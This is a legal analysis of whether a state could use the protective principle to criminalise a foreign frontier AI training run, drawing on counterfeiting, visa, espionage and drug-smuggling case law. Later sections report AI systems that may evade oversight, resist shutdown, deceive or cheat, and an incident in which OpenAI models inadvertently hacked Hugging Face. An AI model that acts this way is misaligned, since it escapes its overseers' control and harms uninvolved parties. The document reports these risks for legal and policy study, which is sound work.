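# Whether catastrophic AI risk could justify jurisdiction under the protective principle

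## What the protective principle is, and the AI case it is tested on

The protective principle is a rule of international law that lets a state apply its own law to what foreigners do abroad when it threatens the state's security or one of a few other interests basic to its existence. The standard example is counterfeiting. A government can make it a crime for a foreigner to forge its banknotes abroad, even if the forger has never entered the country. Italian cities had laws of this kind in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, according to Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime*, a draft treaty with commentary that a group of American lawyers published in 1935 and that still shapes the field.

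A handful of companies in a few countries train the most capable AI models. Some researchers fear a loss of control, in which such a model acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. If the model were a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, the damage would spread beyond the country where it was trained. A state with no such company cannot reduce that danger by regulating at home, however strictly. It may then ask whether the protective principle, which predates this kind of threat, allows it to apply its criminal law to the company abroad.

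### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

Lawyers use "jurisdiction" for two powers that follow very different rules. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law that applies to given people or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to put that law into effect by force, for example by arresting a fugitive, seizing evidence or inspecting facilities (Ryngaert, *International jurisdiction law*, 2023). International law lets a state make law for foreigners abroad in several situations, but almost never lets it enforce that law abroad without the consent of the country concerned. When Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960, the United Nations Security Council passed a resolution condemning the abduction.

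Some writers add a third power, the courts' jurisdiction to adjudicate. It matters little in criminal cases, because courts rarely apply another country's criminal law, as Oxman (2007) points out in *Jurisdiction of States*. A court that tries a foreigner for a crime nearly always applies its own state's statute, so the question is whether the state had the power to pass it.

A state can therefore have a valid law against someone it cannot arrest. It has to wait until that person travels, or ask another government for extradition. Oxman notes that merely passing a statute can still bring protests from other governments, because it implies a threat of enforcement. The protective principle concerns only the power to prescribe, so it might allow a state to make a foreign training run a crime, but it could never authorise a raid on the data centre.

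### The five bases of jurisdiction

A state needs some link to the conduct it regulates. Harvard Research reviewed the criminal codes of its day and found states claiming jurisdiction on five grounds. *Self-Protection in World Society* (Resar, 2025) lists the same five as the accepted grounds today.

Territory covers anything anyone does inside the state's borders, such as a robbery. Nationality covers what the state's own citizens and companies do anywhere in the world, which is how the United States taxes Americans who live overseas. Passive personality depends on the nationality of the victim. The Netherlands, for example, prosecuted suspects over the 2014 shooting down of flight MH17 above Ukraine, which killed 196 Dutch nationals. Universality requires no link to the state, because the crime is so grave, or so harmful to every state, that any of them may try it. Piracy is the oldest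 example. Protection depends on the interest under attack, as with the forged banknotes.

These grounds have never had equal standing. In 1935, Harvard Research called territory fundamental and nationality universally accepted. Most states claimed protective jurisdiction, but a few had misgivings about it, and lawyers generally ranked it as auxiliary. Passive personality ranked last, and Harvard Research thought that probably no state needed it.

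Some lists have six bases for jurisdiction because they separate effects from territory. One is in the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 2018 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. The effects principle lets a state reach foreign conduct that produces substantial effects at home. The usual cases come from competition law, where a country's authorities act against companies abroad that fixed a price and made its consumers pay more. For every basis except universality, the Restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. Ryngaert notes that international law does not define the phrase further.

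### The *Lotus* case, and how custom forms

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, and the collier's captain. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds for manslaughter. France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he had done aboard a French ship, and the two governments agreed to put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

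France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting the trial, while Turkey argued that it was enough if no rule forbade it. In 1927 the court sided with Turkey. It held that a state may not exercise power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule allows it. In making law, however, states have "a wide measure of discretion", limited only by specific prohibitions. The court found no prohibition that applied to the collision. The deaths had happened on a Turkish ship, which the court treated as Turkish territory. It declined to decide whether the victims' nationality alone would have been enough to give Turkey jurisdiction.

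Judge Loder objected in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* (1927) that, on the majority's reasoning, "every door is open" to a state unless treaty or custom has closed it. Later practice has mostly matched Loder's view. *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes how states have come to require a genuine connection, contrary to what the *Lotus* judgment suggested. Ryngaert likewise finds that practice follows the Harvard scheme, in which a state must rely on one of the permissive grounds. Even the judgment's narrow result on collisions did not last, since later law of the sea treaties did not adopt it.

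Lawyers still begin with the *Lotus* case. Its ban on enforcement abroad stands, and its 1927 presumption has never been formally overturned. Resar adds that the judgment identified what is at stake whenever a state's law crosses a border, which is the sovereignty of other states and the position of the individual who may be punished under a foreign law. Oxman calls it unclear whether a state needs a recognised basis for jurisdiction or only the absence of a prohibition, but insists that it must show a sufficient link in either case. The question matters to a state that wants to outlaw training runs elsewhere. On the *Lotus* reasoning, the country where the run takes place would have to find a rule against the foreign law. On the modern view, the state that passed the law has to show that it fits an accepted ground, and it would be wise to prepare for that harder test.

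The uncertainty arises because no general treaty sets the rules on jurisdiction and no specialised court enforces them. The *Lotus* dispute reached judges only because both governments agreed to send it there. The rules come instead from customary international law, which is unwritten and develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. A customary rule forms piece by piece, as one legislature claims a power, other states copy, tolerate or protest the claim, and national courts apply it or refuse to. After enough of these responses, lawyers can tell which claims states accept.

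Most of the evidence of customary law on jurisdiction is therefore domestic. Harvard Research found hardly any leading international precedents apart from the *Lotus* case and one dispute between Mexico and the United States, so it based its draft largely on national codes, statutes and court decisions. A lack of protest also counts as evidence. The judges in the *Lotus* case gave weight to the absence of any known government protest against laws treating an offence as committed wherever its effects occurred. Custom can also change. Oxman remarks that France opposed passive personality jurisdiction in 1927, but French law now uses it for serious offences. Common-law countries long opposed it too, but have come to support its use against terrorism. A new use of the protective principle would have to gain acceptance in the same slow way.

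### The protective principle defined

No binding text defines the principle for all states. Private groups of lawyers wrote the two best-known definitions. One of them, Article 7 of the 1935 Harvard draft, gives a state jurisdiction over crimes that foreigners commit outside its territory "against the security, territorial integrity or political independence of that State", except where the local law guarantees the conduct as a liberty. A separate article covers the forging of money, seals, stamps, passports and public documents. The drafters based this jurisdiction on the nature of the interest injured, regardless of where the act took place or who committed it. They found such provisions in almost every national criminal code they examined. The main exceptions were Britain and the United States, which mostly applied their security laws abroad only to their own nationals.

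Section 412 of the Fourth Restatement is the modern counterpart. As reprinted in H2O's *Protective Principle*, part of an open online casebook, it covers certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is "directed against" the state's security or a few other fundamental interests. Its examples include espionage, some acts of terrorism, murder of officials, counterfeiting, forging official papers, lying under oath to a consul, and conspiring to break immigration or customs law. Resar stresses that the list is open-ended and that governments have never agreed on which interests belong in it. Ryngaert reports that most observers would extend the principle beyond criminal law to administrative rules based on national security, so a state might in theory use it to support a licensing requirement for AI training as well as an outright ban.

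Under the protective principle, the conduct need not be a crime in the country where it happens. Harvard Research defended this on the practical ground that states did a poor job of punishing plots on their own soil against foreign governments, because their laws were patchy and weakly enforced. If the threatened state could act only where local law already condemned the conduct, it would have no remedy in the places where it needed one. This matters for AI because another government's failure to prohibit a training run does not by itself rule out jurisdiction.

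The protective principle is easy to confuse with the effects principle, but much of the argument about AI depends on the difference between them. Section 409 of the Fourth Restatement, in the same casebook's *Territorial Principle*, requires conduct that "has a substantial effect" inside the state, while Section 412, on the protective principle, has no such condition. Ryngaert writes that the principle applies "even absent (direct) territorial effects", and Resar, who wants to limit it, lists the missing requirement among the reasons governments have been able to stretch it so far. If the police raid the forger's workshop before any notes leave it, the country whose currency he copied has suffered no harm, yet the forgery falls squarely within the principle. A state can therefore use the protective principle to act against a threat, whereas under the effects principle it may have to wait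 for the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

### The training run

In a hypothetical case, a company begins a four-month frontier training run, the computation that produces an AI model at least as capable as any yet built. The country where the run takes place, the host state, permits it. Another country, the claiming state, has 50 million people, and its government believes the run could end in a loss of control that would destroy the country along with much else. The claiming state has made such runs a crime under its own law, wherever they happen. The company has no staff, assets, customers or chips from the claiming state.

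Those last facts rule out the easier arguments for jurisdiction. Territorial jurisdiction is unavailable because no part of the run takes place in the claiming state. American courts have sometimes found a territorial link in emails that passed through a server in the United States, or in dollar payments that cleared through a bank in New York, but the example excludes even links this slight. Nationality is unavailable because neither the company nor anyone working for it has the claiming state's nationality. Passive personality requires a victim, and a run still in progress has injured nobody.

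That leaves two alternatives to the protective principle. The effects principle is doubtful because the training run has not yet had any substantial effect in the claiming state. The older wording of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* also covered conduct "intended to have" such an effect, but even that would hardly apply to a company that means no harm. Universality is doubtful because it covers only the crimes that treaties and general international law allow any state to try, and training an AI model is not one of them.

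A case with no links at all is very artificial for the United States. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them by investment value, and 56 per cent of those with reported AI uses. The United States could therefore often use its jurisdiction over the American company that runs a foreign data centre, on the ordinary ground of nationality, without needing the protective principle. Few other governments have that option. In the same data, Chinese companies operated 5 per cent of the total value and foreign operators from all remaining countries a negligible share, although the researchers could not identify an operator for about a third of it. For a country of 50 million that is not one of the two AI powers, having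 no jurisdiction based on nationality over the company that runs a foreign data centre is close to the normal situation.

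## Counterfeit money, false visas, drug ships and spies: the established uses

States have used the protective principle against a fairly short list of offences. Support is widest for using it against forgery, followed by lying to immigration officials, and then spying and treason. Its use against drug smuggling on foreign ships is still disputed. Many of the detailed opinions come from American courts, so they are better evidence of what one government has claimed than of what others have accepted.

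### Forged money and official papers

Article 8 of the Harvard Research draft covers both forging and putting forgeries into circulation. Unlike the article on state security, it makes no exception for liberties guaranteed by local law, because the drafters could hardly imagine a country guaranteeing a right to forge. They also pointed out that governments generally class people who forge money for private gain as ordinary criminals. States reluctant to punish a foreign government's political opponents are willing to punish counterfeiters. Even Soviet Russia, which took little interest in offences against non-proletarian states, punished the forging of foreign currency, with death as the maximum penalty.

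The U.S. Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *United States v. Arjona* (1887), treating the counterfeiting of another country's banknotes as an offence against the law of nations that the United States therefore had a duty to suppress at home. In June 1926 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed a treaty on counterfeiting, according to a League of Nations record (1930). Thirty-one countries and territories signed the resulting treaty at Geneva in April 1929.

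The treaty reprinted in the State Department's *International Convention for the Suppression of Counterfeiting Currency* obliges its members to punish the forging of foreign money as severely as the forging of their own. The offences include attempts and making or obtaining tools for counterfeiting, so a prosecutor does not have to show that anyone spent a false note. Under Article 9, a member country should try a foreigner who counterfeited money abroad and is now on its territory if its law generally allows trials for offences committed abroad, another state has requested his extradition, and he cannot be extradited for a reason unrelated to the offence. But under Article 17, joining the treaty does not affect a state's position on criminal jurisdiction in general. The treaty is therefore better evidence that states condemn counterfeiting than that they accept the protective principle.

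A Texas case of 1882, *Hanks v. The State*, shows why the injured state may want to prosecute a crime itself. A man in Louisiana had forged titles to land in Texas. In a passage Harvard Research quotes, the Texas court observed that Louisiana might not regard this as a crime and would have no interest in punishing it. The court thought the forgery injured Texas as soon as the man committed it, because it affected the title to Texas land.

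The federal courts reasoned similarly about forged military papers. Raymond Birch, a civilian employee of the US Defense Department, lived in West Germany with his wife. A German court convicted them of mistreating a young servant and released them during their appeal on condition that they gave up their passports. They flew to the United States on false military leave orders made out to two nonexistent sergeants. In *United States v. Birch* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld their convictions under American law without discussing their nationality.

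No witness had seen the couple show the forged orders to anyone, but the court held that the crime of using and possessing them was complete when the Birches boarded their flights intending to rely on them. The interest at stake was the integrity of official documents, which forgery damages wherever it occurs. The Birches meant to deceive foreign officials and airline staff, but the court thought the United States had a legitimate interest in assuring other governments that its military passes were genuine.

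This use of the principle is now routine in American law. The *United States Code* (2021) has a separate section on counterfeiting abroad, and *United States Identification Document*, archived U.S. Department of Justice guidance for prosecutors, relies on the principle for forged identity papers. However, the victim must be the state. In *United States v. Columba-Colella* (1979), the Fifth Circuit considered a man who had agreed, in Mexico, to sell a car stolen from an American. It contrasted him with an earlier defendant who had forged stolen US Treasury cheques in Mexico. American courts could try the forger, but the car belonged to a private citizen, whose nationality did not make its sale in Mexico an American crime.

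### Lies told to a consul

Six foreign men entered sham marriages with American women so that they could immigrate outside the usual quotas. Each swore before an American consul abroad that he was married to a US citizen. In *United States v. Rodriguez* (1960), they asked the Southern District of California to dismiss the charges, arguing that it could not try foreigners for what they had done in another country. The court refused. They lost again on appeal in *Rocha v. United States* (1961), where the Ninth Circuit wrote that a state has to be able to defend itself against "those who attack its sovereignty".

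The judges relied partly on the protective principle and partly on the men's later use of their visas to enter the United States. The court described their entry as a harmful effect inside the country and cited cases on territorial jurisdiction. This left some doubt about whether the lie alone would have been enough.

Seven years later, the Second Circuit removed the doubt in *United States v. Pizzarusso* (1968). Jean Philomena Pizzarusso, a Canadian, had falsely sworn to the American consul in Montreal that she had never been arrested and had made only short pleasure trips to the United States. She used her visa to enter the country, and the authorities took her into custody in New York a year later. The court held that her entry was legally irrelevant because the crime was complete when she lied in Montreal. It also said that *Rocha* had mixed two grounds of jurisdiction, territorial and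 protective. If Congress had made entry part of the offence, this would have been a territorial case. Under the protective principle, every element of the crime can occur abroad, and a "potentially adverse effect" on security or government functions is enough.

Thirteen years later, in *United States v. Khalje* (1981), the same court, the Second Circuit, ruled on a case that involved no entry into the United States. Mohammad Khalje had applied in Montreal for a visitor's visa under a false identity, and the consulate never issued one. He argued that nothing had happened in the United States. The court upheld his conviction because the lie could have interfered with the control of immigration. It did so even though American officials had refused him a visa two years earlier on a suspicion of drug involvement that they later admitted had no substantive basis.

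European courts had reached similar results long before. Harvard Research cites a French court that in 1858 tried a foreigner for giving a false name to a French consul abroad to gain admission to France. It also cites a 1929 Austrian decision against someone who showed a forged passport to an Austrian border official stationed on Czech soil. The one contrary American decision is *United States v. Baker* (1955). The judge who wrote it later presided over Pizzarusso's trial and evidently changed his mind.

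The visa cases are narrower than the phrase "potentially adverse effect" suggests. A government worried about a foreign training run could cite the phrase, since a loss of control is a potential effect, but in the visa cases the attack on a government function had already happened. A false oath corrupts the consul's decision at once, whether or not the applicant ever travels, so the courts could ignore what came later. A training run can finish without affecting any procedure of the state claiming jurisdiction, and all of the danger lies in what the model may do afterwards.

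### Spying and treason

Attacks on a state's security are an even older concern than visas. The national codes that Harvard Research collected had varied general clauses on these crimes. Germany's 1871 code covered high treason, Italy's 1930 code covered "crimes against the personality of the State", and Guatemala's even covered crimes against the republic's "tranquillity". Harvard Research nevertheless found that the particular crimes were much the same from one country to the next.

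A modern American example is the prosecution of Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist whom the FBI arrested at a conference in Boston in 1983. Prosecutors accused him of obtaining secret US Navy documents in Mexico and East Germany. In *United States v. Zehe* (1985), a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the Espionage Act applied to foreigners acting abroad and that the protective principle allowed this. A Navy employee who was secretly working with the FBI had handed over the documents with the government's permission. The charge did not depend on any damage to the Navy.

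Britain's best-known case, *Joyce v DPP* (1946), is less straightforward because it rested mainly on allegiance. William Joyce, whom British listeners called Lord Haw-Haw, broadcast propaganda from Germany during the Second World War. He was an American, born in New York, but had obtained a British passport by claiming that he was born in Ireland. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld his conviction for treason. It held that a foreigner who keeps a British passport enjoys the Crown's protection and owes allegiance in return. Lord Jowitt added that no principle of international courtesy required a state to ignore treason committed against it abroad.

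Lawyers often cite *Joyce* for the protective principle, but the decision relied heavily on his passport. Treason is a breach of loyalty, so the court first had to find that Joyce owed loyalty to Britain. Harvard Research takes a comparable approach to foreign officials in a separate article. If a foreigner once worked for a state and later reveals its military secrets, that service gives the state jurisdiction. The company in the hypothetical case has neither kind of tie to the claiming state. *Zehe* is closer to that case, since the physicist owed the United States no loyalty.

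French courts went much further during and after the First World War. One sentenced Urios, a Spanish merchant navy captain, to twenty years for corresponding from neutral Spain with subjects of an enemy power. In the *Bayot* case of 1923, France's highest criminal court accepted jurisdiction over a Belgian who had helped the enemy obtain military supplies in Belgium. It based this on a state's right of legitimate defence.

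Harvard Research, which otherwise supported protective jurisdiction, called these claims inadmissible and "in excess of anything which international law permits". It quoted a French commentator, Garçon, who argued that a neutral commits no crime against France by using his rights under his own country's law, so long as he respects international law. That objection could also apply to a training run, because the company, like Urios, acts in a country that does not object to its conduct. The claiming state could reply that it fears greater harm than a merchant captain's letters might have caused, but France in wartime also feared greater harm than that.

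### Drug smuggling on foreign ships

American courts have stretched the principle beyond forgery, fraud and spying. Resar lists decisions applying it to stowaways and bribery, but most of the argument has been about drug smuggling at sea. The American Law Institute's examples in Section 412 of the Fourth Restatement do not include drug smuggling, although the list is not exhaustive.

On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Ryngaert (2022), in *National Jurisdiction and International Law*, writes that a state may apply its law in a place another state governs if that state consents or if a recognised principle, such as protection, allows it. Many of the drug cases involve both consent and the protective principle, so it is hard to tell how much the principle contributed.

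*United States v. Romero-Galue* (1985) concerned marijuana on a Panamanian ship. The Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether the ship was in American "customs waters". Under the statute, an arrangement with the flag state could turn the sea around a ship into customs waters even far from the coast, so Panama's agreement would have been enough. The court added that the United States could have prosecuted under the protective principle without any arrangement, though it did not need to decide that point.

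The court built on that remark in *United States v. Gonzalez* (1985), which concerned a Honduran vessel carrying marijuana. It held that prosecutors did not have to prove any actual or intended effect in the United States. The conduct only had to be potentially harmful to the country and a crime in most developed legal systems. But the flag state had again consented to the boarding. In *United States v. Martinez-Hidalgo* (1993), another appeals court, the Third Circuit, cited the protective principle in a case against men caught with cocaine on a small boat in the Caribbean. That boat was stateless, so the case did not involve any flag state's rights.

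By then Congress had passed the Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act of 1986, which still governs these prosecutions. Its opening findings describe drug trafficking by sea as universally condemned and a specific threat to American security, language that suits the protective principle well. But in practice, jurisdiction under the Act mostly depends on the ship's status. The Act covers stateless vessels, and foreign vessels whose flag state consents or waives its objection. A defendant cannot avoid prosecution by arguing that it breaches international law, because only a foreign government may raise that point.

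For foreign-flagged ships, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the Pacific coast, wanted evidence about the particular voyage, not just a general threat from drugs. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), it held that constitutional due process requires a sufficient link between the defendant and the United States, so that the prosecution is not arbitrary or unfair. Davis lost because the evidence suggested that he meant to land his marijuana in the country. The court did not reject the protective principle, and cited an earlier decision of its own that had relied on it. It later stopped requiring a link to the United States in cases involving stateless boats.

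The First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and most of New England, disagreed. In *United States v. Cardales* (1999), it required no link between the particular voyage and the United States, because Congress had found that all drug trafficking by ship threatens the nation's security. The flag state had consented in that case too. The court has since relied on other grounds. In *United States v. Aybar-Ulloa* (2021), its full bench upheld a prosecution because the boat was stateless. In *United States v. Dávila-Reyes* (2023), it upheld the convictions of defendants caught on a boat whose captain had claimed Costa Rican nationality for it, without deciding whether the Constitution allows Congress to treat such a boat as stateless.

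In *United States v. Canario-Vilomar* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit held that international law does not limit Congress's constitutional power to punish serious crimes on the high seas. Defendants in Florida therefore have little to gain from arguing about the protective principle. Because the ruling does not depend on what international law allows, it is not evidence of what international law allows.

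Other governments have mostly dealt with the problem by agreement. Under the United Nations drug trafficking convention of 1988, a state that suspects a foreign ship asks the flag state for permission to board it and take action. Ryngaert points out that such treaties bind only the states that join them. If the protective principle already gave every state full power to prosecute, the flag state's permission would still matter for the boarding, which is an act of enforcement, but much less for the trial. American law makes careful provision for consents and waivers, which suggests some doubt about relying on the principle alone.

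### What the accepted uses have in common

The accepted offences share four features. The offender attacks a state's interest deliberately and targets one identifiable state. The act interferes with a function of government, such as issuing money, deciding who may enter or keeping military secrets. Almost every legal system also treats that kind of conduct as wrong.

| | Deliberate attack | Aimed at one state | Strikes a government function | Treated as wrong almost everywhere |
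|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging money or official papers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lying to a consul | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spying and treason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the state attacked |
| Drug smuggling by sea | The smuggling is deliberate | Often not | Indirectly | Yes |
| The training run | The run is deliberate, the harm is not | No | Only if control is lost | No |

Spying fits the last column less well than the other offences, because states punish it when they are the target but commission it against others. Still, each state would recognise spying as an offence if it were the victim. A government that hosts AI companies, by contrast, need not regard a training run as an offence against anyone.

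The established uses do not require actual harm, which is the most useful point in the cases for a state claiming jurisdiction. Khalje never received a visa, and the counterfeiting treaty covers people who have only made the tools.

The obstacles a claiming state faces depend partly on which definition of the principle a court adopts. The *Restatement (Second)* of 1965, which the Second Circuit and the Fourth Circuit both quoted, covers conduct that "threatens" a state's security or the operation of its government. A dangerous training run could meet that test even if nobody intended harm. But the definition also requires that developed legal systems generally recognise the conduct as a crime, and frontier training is lawful. Section 412 of the Fourth Restatement drops that requirement from its text, but it covers conduct "directed against" the state, and a company training a frontier model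 is not directing anything against the claiming state.

Claims over drug smuggling have only some of these features. Nearly every country punishes smuggling, and governments have cooperated against it for decades. But a ship in the Caribbean may be heading anywhere, and its cargo harms a state's population more directly than its government. American judges have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether the general threat from drug trafficking is enough to justify protective jurisdiction, usually in cases where the flag state had consented or the ship had no flag state. There is no comparable international condemnation of the training run, and the host state, whose role corresponds to the flag state's, permits the run.

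The claiming state's best answer is that if the principle covers a false name on a visa form that the consulate rejected, it would be odd if it could not cover something that might destroy the whole country. This argument has force, but it changes the basis of the principle to the scale of the possible harm. The courts in the forgery and visa cases looked at the kind of act and the kind of interest, and none of them weighed how much damage the defendant might do. A single false oath was enough because it attacked the government's control of its borders. A claim based on the size of a possible disaster would need a different argument, beginning with why protection from such a disaster is the kind of interest the principle covers.

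## Whether a foreign training run threatens a vital interest

A state's survival is a vital interest, and the interests listed in the Harvard draft all depend on it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice referred to every state's "fundamental right" to survival. The court was discussing self-defence, but governments are unlikely to dispute that a state's destruction is serious enough for the protective principle to apply. It would be harder for the claiming state to show that a particular training run threatens to destroy it, or to cause some lesser harm that would still qualify.

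Whether a foreign training run threatens a state's vital interest depends largely on which danger the state cites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats AI as a national security problem, distinguishes threats from uncontrolled AI systems, rogue actors and rival states. The state would make a different legal claim for each.

### Three threats and the interests they touch

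Loss of control would endanger everyone, including the host state's own people. If one state loses control of its AI, Hendrycks and colleagues write, it "jeopardizes the security of all states". The claiming state's interest is the survival of the state and its population. Because the danger is not specific to any country, the claiming state will have trouble showing a special link to it, but its interest in survival is no weaker because its neighbours would be destroyed too.

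Lawyers have already made a similar argument about climate change. Two bodies that represent national human rights institutions, the Asia Pacific Forum and the Global Alliance, told the Philippine human rights commission that it could rely on the protective principle against the world's major carbon emitters. They said it did not matter whether the emitters did business in the Philippines, as long as the effects of their activities threatened the country's vital interests, but conceded that there is little consensus on what those interests are. They cited Canada's 1970 law on Arctic pollution and the American Oil Pollution Act of 1990 as precedents. Both laws protect waters off the legislating country's own coast, so they give little support for applying a country's law to a factory or data centre inside another country.

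Dangerous capabilities are a threat even if the model does exactly what people ask of it. A customer might use it for cyberattacks, or a thief might copy its weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run the model. The interest at stake is the working of government, including tax and payment systems, military communications and official records. In one respect this claim has the strongest precedent of the three, because the Harvard draft covers the forgery of seals and passports. Governments now use digital signatures to authenticate documents, including the chips in passports, and a model that helped people forge those signatures would threaten the same interest.

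The company, however, is closer to a toolmaker than to the forger. The 1929 counterfeiting treaty covers toolmakers only if they act fraudulently and their tools are specially suited to forging money. Like a good printing press, a general-purpose model that a company trains openly for ordinary customers does not fit that description.

A decisive military advantage for the host state would threaten the claiming state's political independence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI-enabled cyberweapons that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure, sensors that could locate hidden nuclear submarines, and missile defences that could leave an adversary unable to strike back. A defence ministry would recognise these capabilities as a threat to national security more readily than it would a loss of control.

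Yet this claim is the weakest in law, because states may generally arm themselves. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a sovereign state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. States without nuclear weapons accept such a rule when they join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but no comparable treaty restricts frontier training. If the host state may lawfully build the weapon itself, another state can hardly make it a crime for a company there to help. The claim would also have no clear limit, since rival states could use it to indict each other's missile engineers.

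Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to answer this kind of threat by deterrence, including threats to sabotage a rival's data centres. The protective principle would not authorise any of this. A state claiming jurisdiction would do best to rely mainly on loss of control, add dangerous capabilities as a further ground, and leave out the military balance, since raising it would invite the host state to reply that the training run is part of its own national defence.

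### The evidence on loss of control

More than 100 experts worked on Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). According to a summary of the report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, AI systems might escape human control if they could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Current systems may show early signs of these abilities, but experts' views on how likely loss of control is vary widely.

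The document is more useful in a legal dispute because its contributors include both Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned of human extinction, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are much more sceptical about superintelligence. Both governments could therefore accept it as common ground. It would establish that serious people consider a loss of control possible but have not agreed how likely it is.

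Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the work, thinks the evidence has improved. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the report's launch, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Researchers had since seen early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise its circumstances, such as being tested. All three can contribute to a loss of control, though a model can show them all and still be easy to switch off.

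At least one real accident has also happened. In July 2026, models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. The episode was very far from a catastrophe, but Hugging Face was an outsider that had not agreed to take the risk, and a state claiming jurisdiction would say the same of itself.

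Many AI researchers worry about catastrophic risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has long considered an AI takeover a real possibility.

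A judge would take such views seriously, but would also notice that they provide little evidence about one company's run. The survey covered everything that all developers might do this century, and a researcher who says that a catastrophe could happen has not said how likely it is. These are also personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk among subjects that still need research.

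Some forecasters expect the most capable systems to arrive only decades from now. If they are right, a four-month run in 2026 is unlikely to produce a superintelligence. The claiming state could answer that a model would not need to outdo people at everything to escape control, and might need only to be very good at hacking and deception. But the state would then have to show that this run is likely to produce such a model.

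Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world gradually. They argue that AI methods can improve quickly, but they expect people and organisations to adopt AI slowly.

If they are right that the effects of AI will arrive slowly, through many later decisions about how to use it, a training run is an early step that leaves time to intervene. Their policy advice also centres on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A country can build resilience at home, which weakens the claiming state's argument that it can protect itself only by asserting jurisdiction abroad, especially for cyberattacks, where better defences plainly help. Resilience might be worth very little against a superintelligence that nobody can stop, but the likelihood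 of that scenario is in dispute.

Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and say that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely. They rely instead on the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. They derive a duty on states to regulate AI from this principle and the human right to life.

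If Druzin and colleagues are right, the host state may be breaking international law by letting the run go ahead unregulated. Such a breach would help the claiming state politically and perhaps in a dispute between the two governments. But a state's failure to regulate its own companies does not automatically let other states regulate them. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires.

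### The evidence on dangerous capabilities

The claiming state has firmer evidence here, much of it from governments. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on the risk that attackers would use frontier AI against computer systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months", the alliance wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

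In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies also warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted testers the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). AI companies may gain from making their products sound formidable, but OpenAI was also holding back part of a product, which makes its announcement harder to dismiss as advertising.

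On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were withholding their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Although the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, both now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

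Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up the same change. It described the discoveries, together with the older worry about quantum computers, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). British officials confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography now in use. Other American officials tried to calm people down, and one told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, that "bank accounts are not being drained".

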